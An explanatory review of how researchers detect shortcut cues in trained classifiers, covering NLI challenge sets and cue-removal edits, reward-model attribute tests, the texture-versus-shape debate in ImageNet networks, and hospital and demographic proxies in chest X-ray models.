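| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that is... | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
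| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." |

The MultiNLI training data contain few counterexamples to these rules. Lexical overlap gives the right answer for 2,158 training pairs and the wrong one for 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a classifier could handle them with a separate rule about negation and still use lexical overlap for other pairs.

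To test for the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set (a test set that concentrates on cases where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer). For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and a program produced 1,000 pairs from each template. A classifier that follows the heuristic should get nearly everything right in the first half and nearly everything wrong in the second.

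BERT came close to that pattern. It scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS it scored 95%, 99% and 98% where the three heuristics were right, but only 16%, 4% and 16% where they were wrong, although guessing would give 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested RoBERTa, a slightly later network. It scored 81% where lexical overlap was misleading, much better than BERT, and 30% and 41% on the other two misleading parts.

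People also find HANS harder than ordinary pairs. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample of it, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why nearly all of BERT's errors were on non-entailments.

HANS is limited as a test of reliance because every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, so the overlap never varies. A low score is consistent with a classifier using the heuristics, but a classifier that answered "entailment" to any short, simple pair would get the same score.

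A high score can mislead as well. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs in the style of HANS to BERT's training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS. They then left some templates out of the added data to see whether BERT had learned a general lesson. BERT did well on some of these templates. But when the added data contained passive sentences only as non-entailments, BERT got 0% on passives that were entailments, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another. On a separate set of misleading pairs about comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

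### Small edits that change the label

Building a challenge set requires guessing the shortcut first. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that doesn't require this. A dataset's creators take examples from its test set and change each one slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. Any artifacts in the original mostly remain and still point to the old answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

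In one of their ten datasets, the task is to say which of two events came first. In the original sentence, Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". The edited version replaces "once" with "before". Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the classifier gets every version right, including the original.

Models scored lower on the edited examples for all ten datasets. For four of the datasets, Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on examples that other members of the group had edited.

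| Dataset | Network, original | Network, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (reading comprehension) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (reading comprehension) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The edits made Quoref noticeably harder for people, which explains part of the network's drop there. On IMDb, however, people's scores fell by 0.4 points while the network's fell by 9.6. This comparison with people was missing for SNLI's "hard" pairs.

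Checking whether a model gets both the original and edited versions of an input right can reveal more than measuring its accuracy on each version separately. In one test, a parser had to decide what a phrase modifies in sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". It was right on 64.7% of 150 originals and 46.0% of the edited versions, but it got both sentences right in only 17.3% of the pairs. These figures imply that it got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of the pairs, which is what would happen if it usually chose the same attachment regardless of what followed "with".

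Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the classifier doesn't follow the right rule near that example, but passing shows little because nobody can write every possible edit.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit text so that a different label applied, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For SNLI, the workers edited only the premise or only the hypothesis. For example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the pair neutral.

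They tested BERT, trained on the full SNLI data, and a simpler network trained on the hypotheses alone.

| Test pairs | BERT | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.4% | 69.0% |
| Edited premise | 54.3% | 15.4% |
| Edited hypothesis | 74.3% | 53.2% |

When only the premise changes, the hypothesis-only network's accuracy falls far below the 34.6% it would get by always choosing the most common label. BERT gets 54.3%, well above that baseline, so it was using the premise, but its accuracy also dropped by 36 points. This agrees with what Srikanth and Rudinger found for RoBERTa.

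Edited hypotheses are a weaker test, because the hypothesis-only network still classified 53.2% of them correctly. The workers must have introduced new artifacts while removing old ones. For instance, "no" was among the words they most often inserted when turning an entailment into a contradiction.

Edits can also serve as training data. BERT trained on 1,700 original film reviews and their edited versions reached 88.5% accuracy on original reviews and 95.1% on edited ones. When trained on the originals alone, it reached 87.4% and 82.2%. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that when several features determine the label, workers looking for a small change may edit only a few of them, and a classifier trained on the result may neglect the others. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, two people editing the same review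 often changed different places, and their edits overlapped by only 25.5% on average.

### Removing the cue and keeping the label

Editing an input so that its correct label changes shows whether a classifier follows the intended concept, but if the classifier fails, the test doesn't identify the cue that misled it. UNMASK, an automated procedure by Ravuru and Srivastava, starts from specific cues and removes them one example at a time. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI.

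GPT-4o, a language model, looks at batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns as possible cues. Each suggestion includes a line of Python code that returns true or false for any sentence pair, for instance by checking whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if it doesn't. This produced 625 suggestions from 5,000 MultiNLI pairs, and 172 remained after repairs and the removal of duplicates.

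**Screening.** The next step is to test whether each cue correlates with each label. The odds of a label are the number of examples with it divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio is the odds where the cue is present divided by the odds where it is absent. If five out of six pairs with a cue are contradictions, compared with a third of the other pairs, the odds are 5 and 0.5 and the ratio is 10. A cue had to reach a ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test on 70% of the pairs, and then do both again on the other 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava kept ten of the cues that passed, ranked by a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision. They also checked that the networks predicted the linked label unusually often when the cue was present but that label was wrong. All ten cues passed this check for both networks.

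GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the label. The Python code confirms that the cue is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without being shown the original label, and the edit is accepted only if the two labels match. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

**Measuring the shift.** For each accepted edit, the shift is the probability of the linked label after the edit minus the probability before it:

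$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}})$$

A fall in the probability of "contradiction" from 0.90 to 0.82 is a shift of −0.08, or −8 points. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a cue as used if the average shift was below −3 points and statistically significant. The table gives averages over three training runs. The shifts appear to be for BERT, since RoBERTa's were smaller than 3 points for the cues confirmed only for BERT.

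| Cue | Linked label | Odds ratio | Mean shift (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
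| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
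| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

The procedure confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The nine fall into only three groups, with three versions of word overlap, five cues involving negation or absolute words, and one for length. Researchers already knew about all of these, so it is reassuring that the method rediscovered them without help.

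Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last cue to show that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses a cue. The principle is right, but this cue is a poor example. It occurred in 1% of the contradictions in the smaller part of the data, or about five pairs. The editing stage had only 27 usable pairs, and they estimated that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting the effect. The average shift of −7.4 points was larger than for two cues they did confirm. It is therefore unknown whether BERT uses this cue.

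They then used the confirmed cues to retrain BERT to depend on them less. The most successful method pairs the main network with a weak one that receives only the cues, so that the main network gains less by learning them. It also gives more weight to examples where a cue and its usual label don't go together. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.41% to 64.99%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. The elaborate search for cues accounts for only part of this gain. With a simpler version of the method that leaves out the weighting, UNMASK's cues gave 63.8%, and a list of ten words chosen by PMI gave 60.5% (in a single training run).

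### Did the edit change only the cue?

Rewriting a sentence changes more than the cue, and may change the label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept their label: 45 of 50 for MultiNLI, and 49 of 50 for a second dataset of online comments. Even a few label changes can matter, because the measured shifts are small. If a tenth of the edits changed the label, a perfect classifier could show an average shift of up to −10 points without using any cue. The true contribution of label changes is probably smaller, because the five MultiNLI failures were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely", and a lenient count would pass all 50. Still, five checked edits per cue are too few to rule out that label changes produced much of a 7-point shift.

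An edit can also make an example harder without changing its label. Removing the words shared by the two sentences of an entailment means paraphrasing, and the classifier then has to recognise the paraphrase. Because the original examples came from the training data, a classifier may also be unusually confident about them and lose confidence after any change.

The sentiment results partly address these concerns. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb, and found ten cues in each, mostly words such as "terrible" and "superb". Five cues in SST-2 and eight in IMDb had enough examples to test, and none of the 13 was confirmed. The average shifts were about −0.3 and −0.7 points, so rewriting a training example doesn't always lower the classifier's confidence. RoBERTa's small shifts on three of the MultiNLI cues support the same conclusion, because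 both networks received identical edits.

BERT may still use sentiment words despite the sentiment result. An editor who removes "terrible" but keeps a review negative must leave or add other criticism, which BERT evidently recognises too. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this, explaining that sentiment words are what the task measures. By that standard, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" seem out of place among their cues for toxic comments, since insults are surely part of what a toxicity classifier should detect. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest shift.

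Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a more direct reply to the problem of unwanted changes. They study reward models, which score a language model's responses and whose scores developers use to train it. To measure the effect of, say, a positive tone, they ask GPT-4o to rewrite each response with the opposite tone and change nothing else. GPT-4o also tends to correct typing errors, which raises the score whichever way the tone changes. So they have it rewrite the rewritten response back again, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing one of them with the original. For a response *y* that has the attribute at the start, the estimate is

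$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0))$$

where *R* is the reward and Re(*y*, 0) and Re(*y*, 1) are rewrites without and with the attribute. Both terms have been through GPT-4o, so its habitual corrections should cancel.

They checked this with an attribute that should make no difference, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review began "It wsa great to see smoe" and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two rewards suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. Rewriting the corrected review to begin with "It" left the reward at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the whole dataset, the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero however many typos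 they added, while the estimate from single rewrites became steadily worse.

The cancellation assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions of rewriting and that they add to the reward separately from the attribute. A rewriter that adds useful facts when it lengthens a response but doesn't remove them when it shortens one would break the first assumption. This matters for the result in *RATE* that reward models' well-known preference for long responses may be mainly an artifact of comparing different responses. The double rewrite measures the effect of length as GPT-4o adds and removes it, and people who write long answers may add something else. Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of the rewrites is subjective. UNMASK compares each edited text with the original. Applying the same correction, with a second edit that puts the cue back, would make the comparison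 fairer.

### Removing several cues at once

In one of UNMASK's edits, the original premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may all take the pagoda form. The hypothesis contradicts this on the grounds that "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o removed "all" from the premise and reworded the hypothesis so that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown". This edit removed four of the ten cues, and the resulting shift counts towards all four.

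Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the shift as an upper limit on what any one cue contributes. This limit holds only if the removed cues favour the same label. For example, the two texts in a pair can share many words, which favours "entailment", and also contain a negation, which favours "contradiction". Removing both cues could hide the effect of each.

Their better answer is to remove one cue and preserve the others, which they did for the dataset of online comments. When they removed the cues together, all ten were confirmed for both networks. When they removed them one at a time, every cue except interjections was still confirmed for BERT. Joint removal therefore seems to have exaggerated the effect of the cues only slightly in this dataset. That may not hold for MultiNLI, because its texts and cues are very different and they report only joint removal for it.

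Another flaw in the temple edit is that the edited text still contains a negation, "cannot". The code reported that the cue was gone because UNMASK's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". An edit like this measures the classifier's reliance on the listed words, so it may underestimate reliance on negation in general.

### Surface cues in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models in which each prompt comes with a preferred response and rejected ones. They found cues in five of its six parts:

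- **Focus:** responses of more than 300 words were more often rejected (odds ratio 6.39), as were those with more than three bullet points (6.11).
- **Safety:** apologetic words such as "sorry" went with preferred responses (25.5). A refusal to a request about personal information did so even more strongly (161).
- **Math:** an offer to help solve the problem "step by step" went with preferred responses (22.7).
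- **Factuality:** section headings went with preferred responses (2.83).
- **Ties:** responses much longer than the prompt were more often rejected (2.0), and those naming a Harry Potter house were more often preferred (3.6).

In the sixth part, which tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate cues passed the screening.

These are only correlations in the data, because no reward model was tested. They show how a reward model could score well for the wrong reason, for example by preferring short answers in the Focus part. Some of the cues may not be proxies. Declining to reveal personal information is often the right response, so a refusal can be what the benchmark is meant to reward.

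Testing whether a reward model uses such cues requires matched pairs of responses, as in *RATE*. Researchers also use matched pairs to test safety classifiers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software that runs paired tests for length, confidence, formatting, flattery and repetition on any single reward model. The software comes with only a few pairs, and Nadaf recommends that users write their own.

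### Cues that nobody has written down

UNMASK can find only what a line of code can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic, style and other aspects of meaning among the things it misses. *RATE*'s method is more flexible because researchers can ask for a more helpful or less complex response in ordinary English, but they still have to think of the attribute.

UNMASK can miss even cues that are easy to express. Kaushik and colleagues found that simple classifiers of IMDb reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. A line of code could check for these genre words, but all ten of UNMASK's cues for IMDb were words of praise or criticism, which correlate more strongly with the label. UNMASK confirmed none of the ten, but this isn't evidence about whether classifiers rely on genre words.

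Edits that change the label can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified beforehand. Kaushik and colleagues did not tell their workers to look for genre words, and the workers generally left these words unchanged because they did not affect whether a review was favourable. The accuracy of a support vector machine, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, fell from 80.0% on the original reviews to 51.0% on the edited ones. Its list of weights was short enough to inspect, which revealed its reliance on genre words. BERT's accuracy fell by about 5 points on the same reviews, but BERT has no such list, so the cause of its drop cannot be found in the same way.

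## Which cues do image classifiers use?

Like BERT, image networks have no short list of weights to inspect, so researchers edit pictures to find out which cues the networks use. Much of this work concerns networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One experiment found that these networks recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or skin, whereas people use shape. A later experiment found that the networks depend much more on local shape than on texture. Both experiments tested ResNet-50, and differences in how the pictures were edited explain a good part of the disagreement.

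### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday categories. They first made simple edits, including black silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. Such pictures look nothing like ImageNet photographs, so the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because networks ignore shape.

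They therefore made 1,280 cue-conflict images by style transfer, a technique that applies the surface patterns of one picture to another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Ten people and four networks sorted the images into the 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked one of 16 icons.

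The score, usually called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and four networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The researchers concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

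They also concluded that the networks' bias toward texture comes from their training data rather than their design. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained another ResNet-50 on these images. Its shape bias was 81%.

### Objections to the pictures and the buttons

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the method:

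- **The textures carry other cues.** They include colour and pieces of shape. The "texture" of a bottle, for instance, was a photograph of many bottles side by side.
- **Texture covers the whole picture.** Style transfer repaints the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from every part of the picture, so it receives more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category.
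- **The buttons show shapes.** The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged anyone who was unsure towards shape.

A control experiment in the original study supports the second criticism. Geirhos and colleagues cut object outlines out of texture pictures and left the background white, and the networks' preference for texture was less pronounced. (They warn that these pictures are harder to interpret, because shape and texture are less clearly separate in them.)

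The third criticism can explain only the people's answers, and nobody knows to what extent. Burgert and colleagues labeled the buttons with category names in their own experiment, but they didn't show people any cue-conflict images.

### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also broke up the object's parts, which they call local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine surface detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph.

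The table gives accuracy on the edited pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

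With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images without texture but only 28% on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias but depend heavily on local shape. They also conclude that training can reduce this dependence, because the same design did much better without local shape after a modern training procedure. Modern training doesn't always have this effect, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network trained that way, kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape.

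### Preferring a cue and needing it

The two results can both be right, because which cue a network follows when cues conflict is a separate question from which cues it needs when they agree. For example, a network might give a category 3 points if its texture is present and 2 points if its shape is, then choose the category with the highest total. An image of a cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for elephant and 2 for cat, so the network classifies it as an elephant. Its shape bias over all such images is 0%.

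An ordinary photograph of an elephant gets 5 points as an elephant and none as a cat. It still gets 2 points as an elephant without the texture and 3 without the shape, so the network can classify ordinary photographs correctly from either cue alone, even though it always classifies by texture when the two conflict.

Both experiments measure a classifier's reliance on a cue by changing it. Geirhos and colleagues replaced an image's texture with that of another category, while Burgert and colleagues weakened the original cue.

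A cue-conflict test can therefore rank two cues, but it can't show that a network is unable to recognise the lower-ranked one. Removing a cue shows how much accuracy the network loses without it, but this can miss a cue that the network uses when another cue can take its place, as in the example. The loss also includes any harm from the edit itself. Shuffling a picture, for instance, adds straight edges between the pieces, and Burgert and colleagues accept that such side effects may influence the networks.

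### How much damage does each edit do?

The columns of the table are hard to compare because the edits were probably not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues scored how much texture and shape survived each edit, with 1 for an untouched picture. At almost the same settings as in the experiment, the smoothing filter left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18. ResNet-50 may have performed better with texture reduced than with shape reduced partly because about half of the texture remained.

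Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put the edits on a common scale. They describe every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and compute *J*, the spread between the 16 categories divided by the spread within them. The damage that an edit does is then

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

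The semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0.25 if an edit lowers *J* from 4 to 3. An ordinary blur reduced texture, and stretching and squeezing the picture disrupted shape, each at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur than from the distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

This reverses the earlier result, partly because of the matching and partly because Jiang and colleagues used different edits. At one representative pair of settings, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after distortion.

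Blurring also weakens edges. On one of their two measures of shape, the blurred pictures scored only 0.57. The networks may therefore have lost some accuracy because local shape was missing. The most cautious reading of both studies is that these networks need fine local detail, and that whether this detail counts as texture or as local shape depends largely on the choice of edit. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the edits, networks, pictures and features they used.

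A separate problem with the cue-conflict score is that it ignores answers that name neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When networks could choose from all of ImageNet's categories, they named the shape on 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%, on average, so the score ignores most of their answers.

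A rising shape bias can therefore mean that a network is getting worse at textures. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they stored networks' numbers at lower and lower precision. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose as accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. On pictures made to isolate each cue, the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

Those pictures come from 20 new categories, half of which people recognise mainly by shape (clocks, hourglasses) and half by texture (strawberries, brain coral). Kim and colleagues score a network by where the right category ranks in its list of guesses, rather than by counting right answers, so first place scores 1, second place 1/2, and hundredth place 1/100. A network's texture preference is its average texture score divided by the sum of its average shape and texture scores.

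ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the near-even result comes from categories chosen for their especially clear shape or texture, so it may not hold for ordinary categories. The strong texture preference found in 2018 seems to depend on the particular images, although none of these studies shows that texture is unimportant.

The cues a classifier uses also depend on the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and medical images too. Reducing texture hurt performance most on satellite images, where categories such as fields and residential areas are largely patterns. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets. Colour can be a sign of disease in skin or a tissue sample, but it could also indicate which camera or laboratory produced the image. Removing colour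 affects both kinds of information, so this test can't determine which one the network used.

### Pneumonia or the hospital

In medical images, the proxy is often a trace of where or how the image was taken. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% from Indiana.

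A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sites (an internal test) and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana (an external test). The internal figure is misleading even about performance at the two training sites, because the AUROC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone.

The pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital because the hospital an image comes from strongly predicts whether it shows pneumonia. In the two collections together, 91% of the pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without pneumonia come from NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients only by hospital gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

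A network can easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. One trained to do so was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray, so covering the token wouldn't hide the hospital.

This shows that the information is available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia in the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. The sets differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

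| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, internal | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on internal images and external ones from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the internal score was, with no such gain in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. It is less certain that this also made them worse in Indiana. The external scores are lower for every unbalanced set, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

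Training on data from several hospitals may still have helped. The network trained on all the data from NIH and Mount Sinai had a higher AUROC in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), although the margins of error overlap here as well.

Using images from one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. A network could tell whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

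### COVID-19 and the marks outside the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so the source matched the label every time. The pneumonia data, by contrast, included both sick and healthy patients from each hospital, and Waterbirds includes some waterbirds on land backgrounds and some landbirds on water backgrounds.

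DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. The second used two collections from the same region of Spain, which they expected to be safer. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

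DeGrave and colleagues' networks did almost perfectly on new images from the dataset they were trained on and much worse on images from the other dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks tested with stricter labels, which counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

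Heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that seem to matter most to the output, highlighted the lungs in some images and the corners, the diaphragm, or the letters and tokens that mark left and right in others. To check the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between one positive and one negative X-ray, then compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

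They measured the output in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of COVID-19. In the negative image, the new marker raised the log odds from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one half. Judging by the reported significance level, only four of the random patches raised the log odds more.

In the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, a larger fall than any random patch caused. The probability only fell from almost 100% to 98.7%, so the network would still have classified the image as "COVID-19". Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.5, but the probability stayed below 1%. The network clearly used these marks, but in two of the three examples other evidence was enough to keep its classification the same.

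DeGrave and colleagues also trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generated images differed from the originals in their markers and borders, and also in how cloudy the lungs were, which is a real sign of the disease. The classifiers usually changed their answers on these images. Because many features changed at once, this test can't show how much each contributed.

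They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance comes from real signs of COVID-19. About half of the performance disappears at new hospitals, and they argue that some of the rest may come from proxies that also work there. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the performance comes from such proxies.

### Age, sex and race

A patient's sex is one proxy for COVID-19 that could still work in an external test. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise sex from X-rays at both new and familiar hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both, a classifier could gain accuracy by detecting men. The researchers didn't test whether their classifiers did this.

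*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained to predict age, sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, which fits the known differences in heart structure. Their predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly to them. Further experiments suggested that the networks were using other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. A classifier that appears to use race may therefore be using something correlated with it.

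Recent audits look for many such cues at once. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit from 2026, searches for them in the representations of medical image networks. The documented problems it lists include scanner identity as a cue for hip fractures, and biases linked to sex, age and scanner manufacturer in programs that outline organs. *RoentMod*, also from 2026, edits chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts. Editing an image comes closer to testing whether a network uses a cue than searching its representations does.

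A diagnosis that depends on age or sex isn't always faulty. Doctors consider both, and many diseases are more common in some groups. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave gives the example of a system that classifies a patient as elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. He calls this shortcut "not wrong per se", but objects that a doctor would expect the result to reflect signs of disease in the image.

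The objection matters in practice because the doctor may count age twice. Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 20 for a young patient and four times as high for an old one, and the signs in an X-ray triple the odds. The correct odds for an old patient with these signs are 12 to 20, a probability of 38%. If the classifier has already included age, but the doctor thinks its output reflects only the visible signs and multiplies by four again, the odds become 48 to 20, a probability of 71%.

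Age is thus a proxy if the label is "this X-ray shows signs of COVID-19", but evidence if the label is "this patient has COVID-19". To count as evidence, age must also have the same link with the disease where the classifier will be used, and the doctor must know that the classifier uses it. DeGrave and colleagues recommend labels closer to the first kind, such as a numerical grade for the visible signs.

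The apparent effect of race needs more cautious interpretation than that of age or sex, because it may come from the hospital, the scanner or other illnesses. The labels can also be wrong. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, a classifier that recognises the group will learn to miss it too, and a test that uses the same doctors' labels will count those mistakes as correct.

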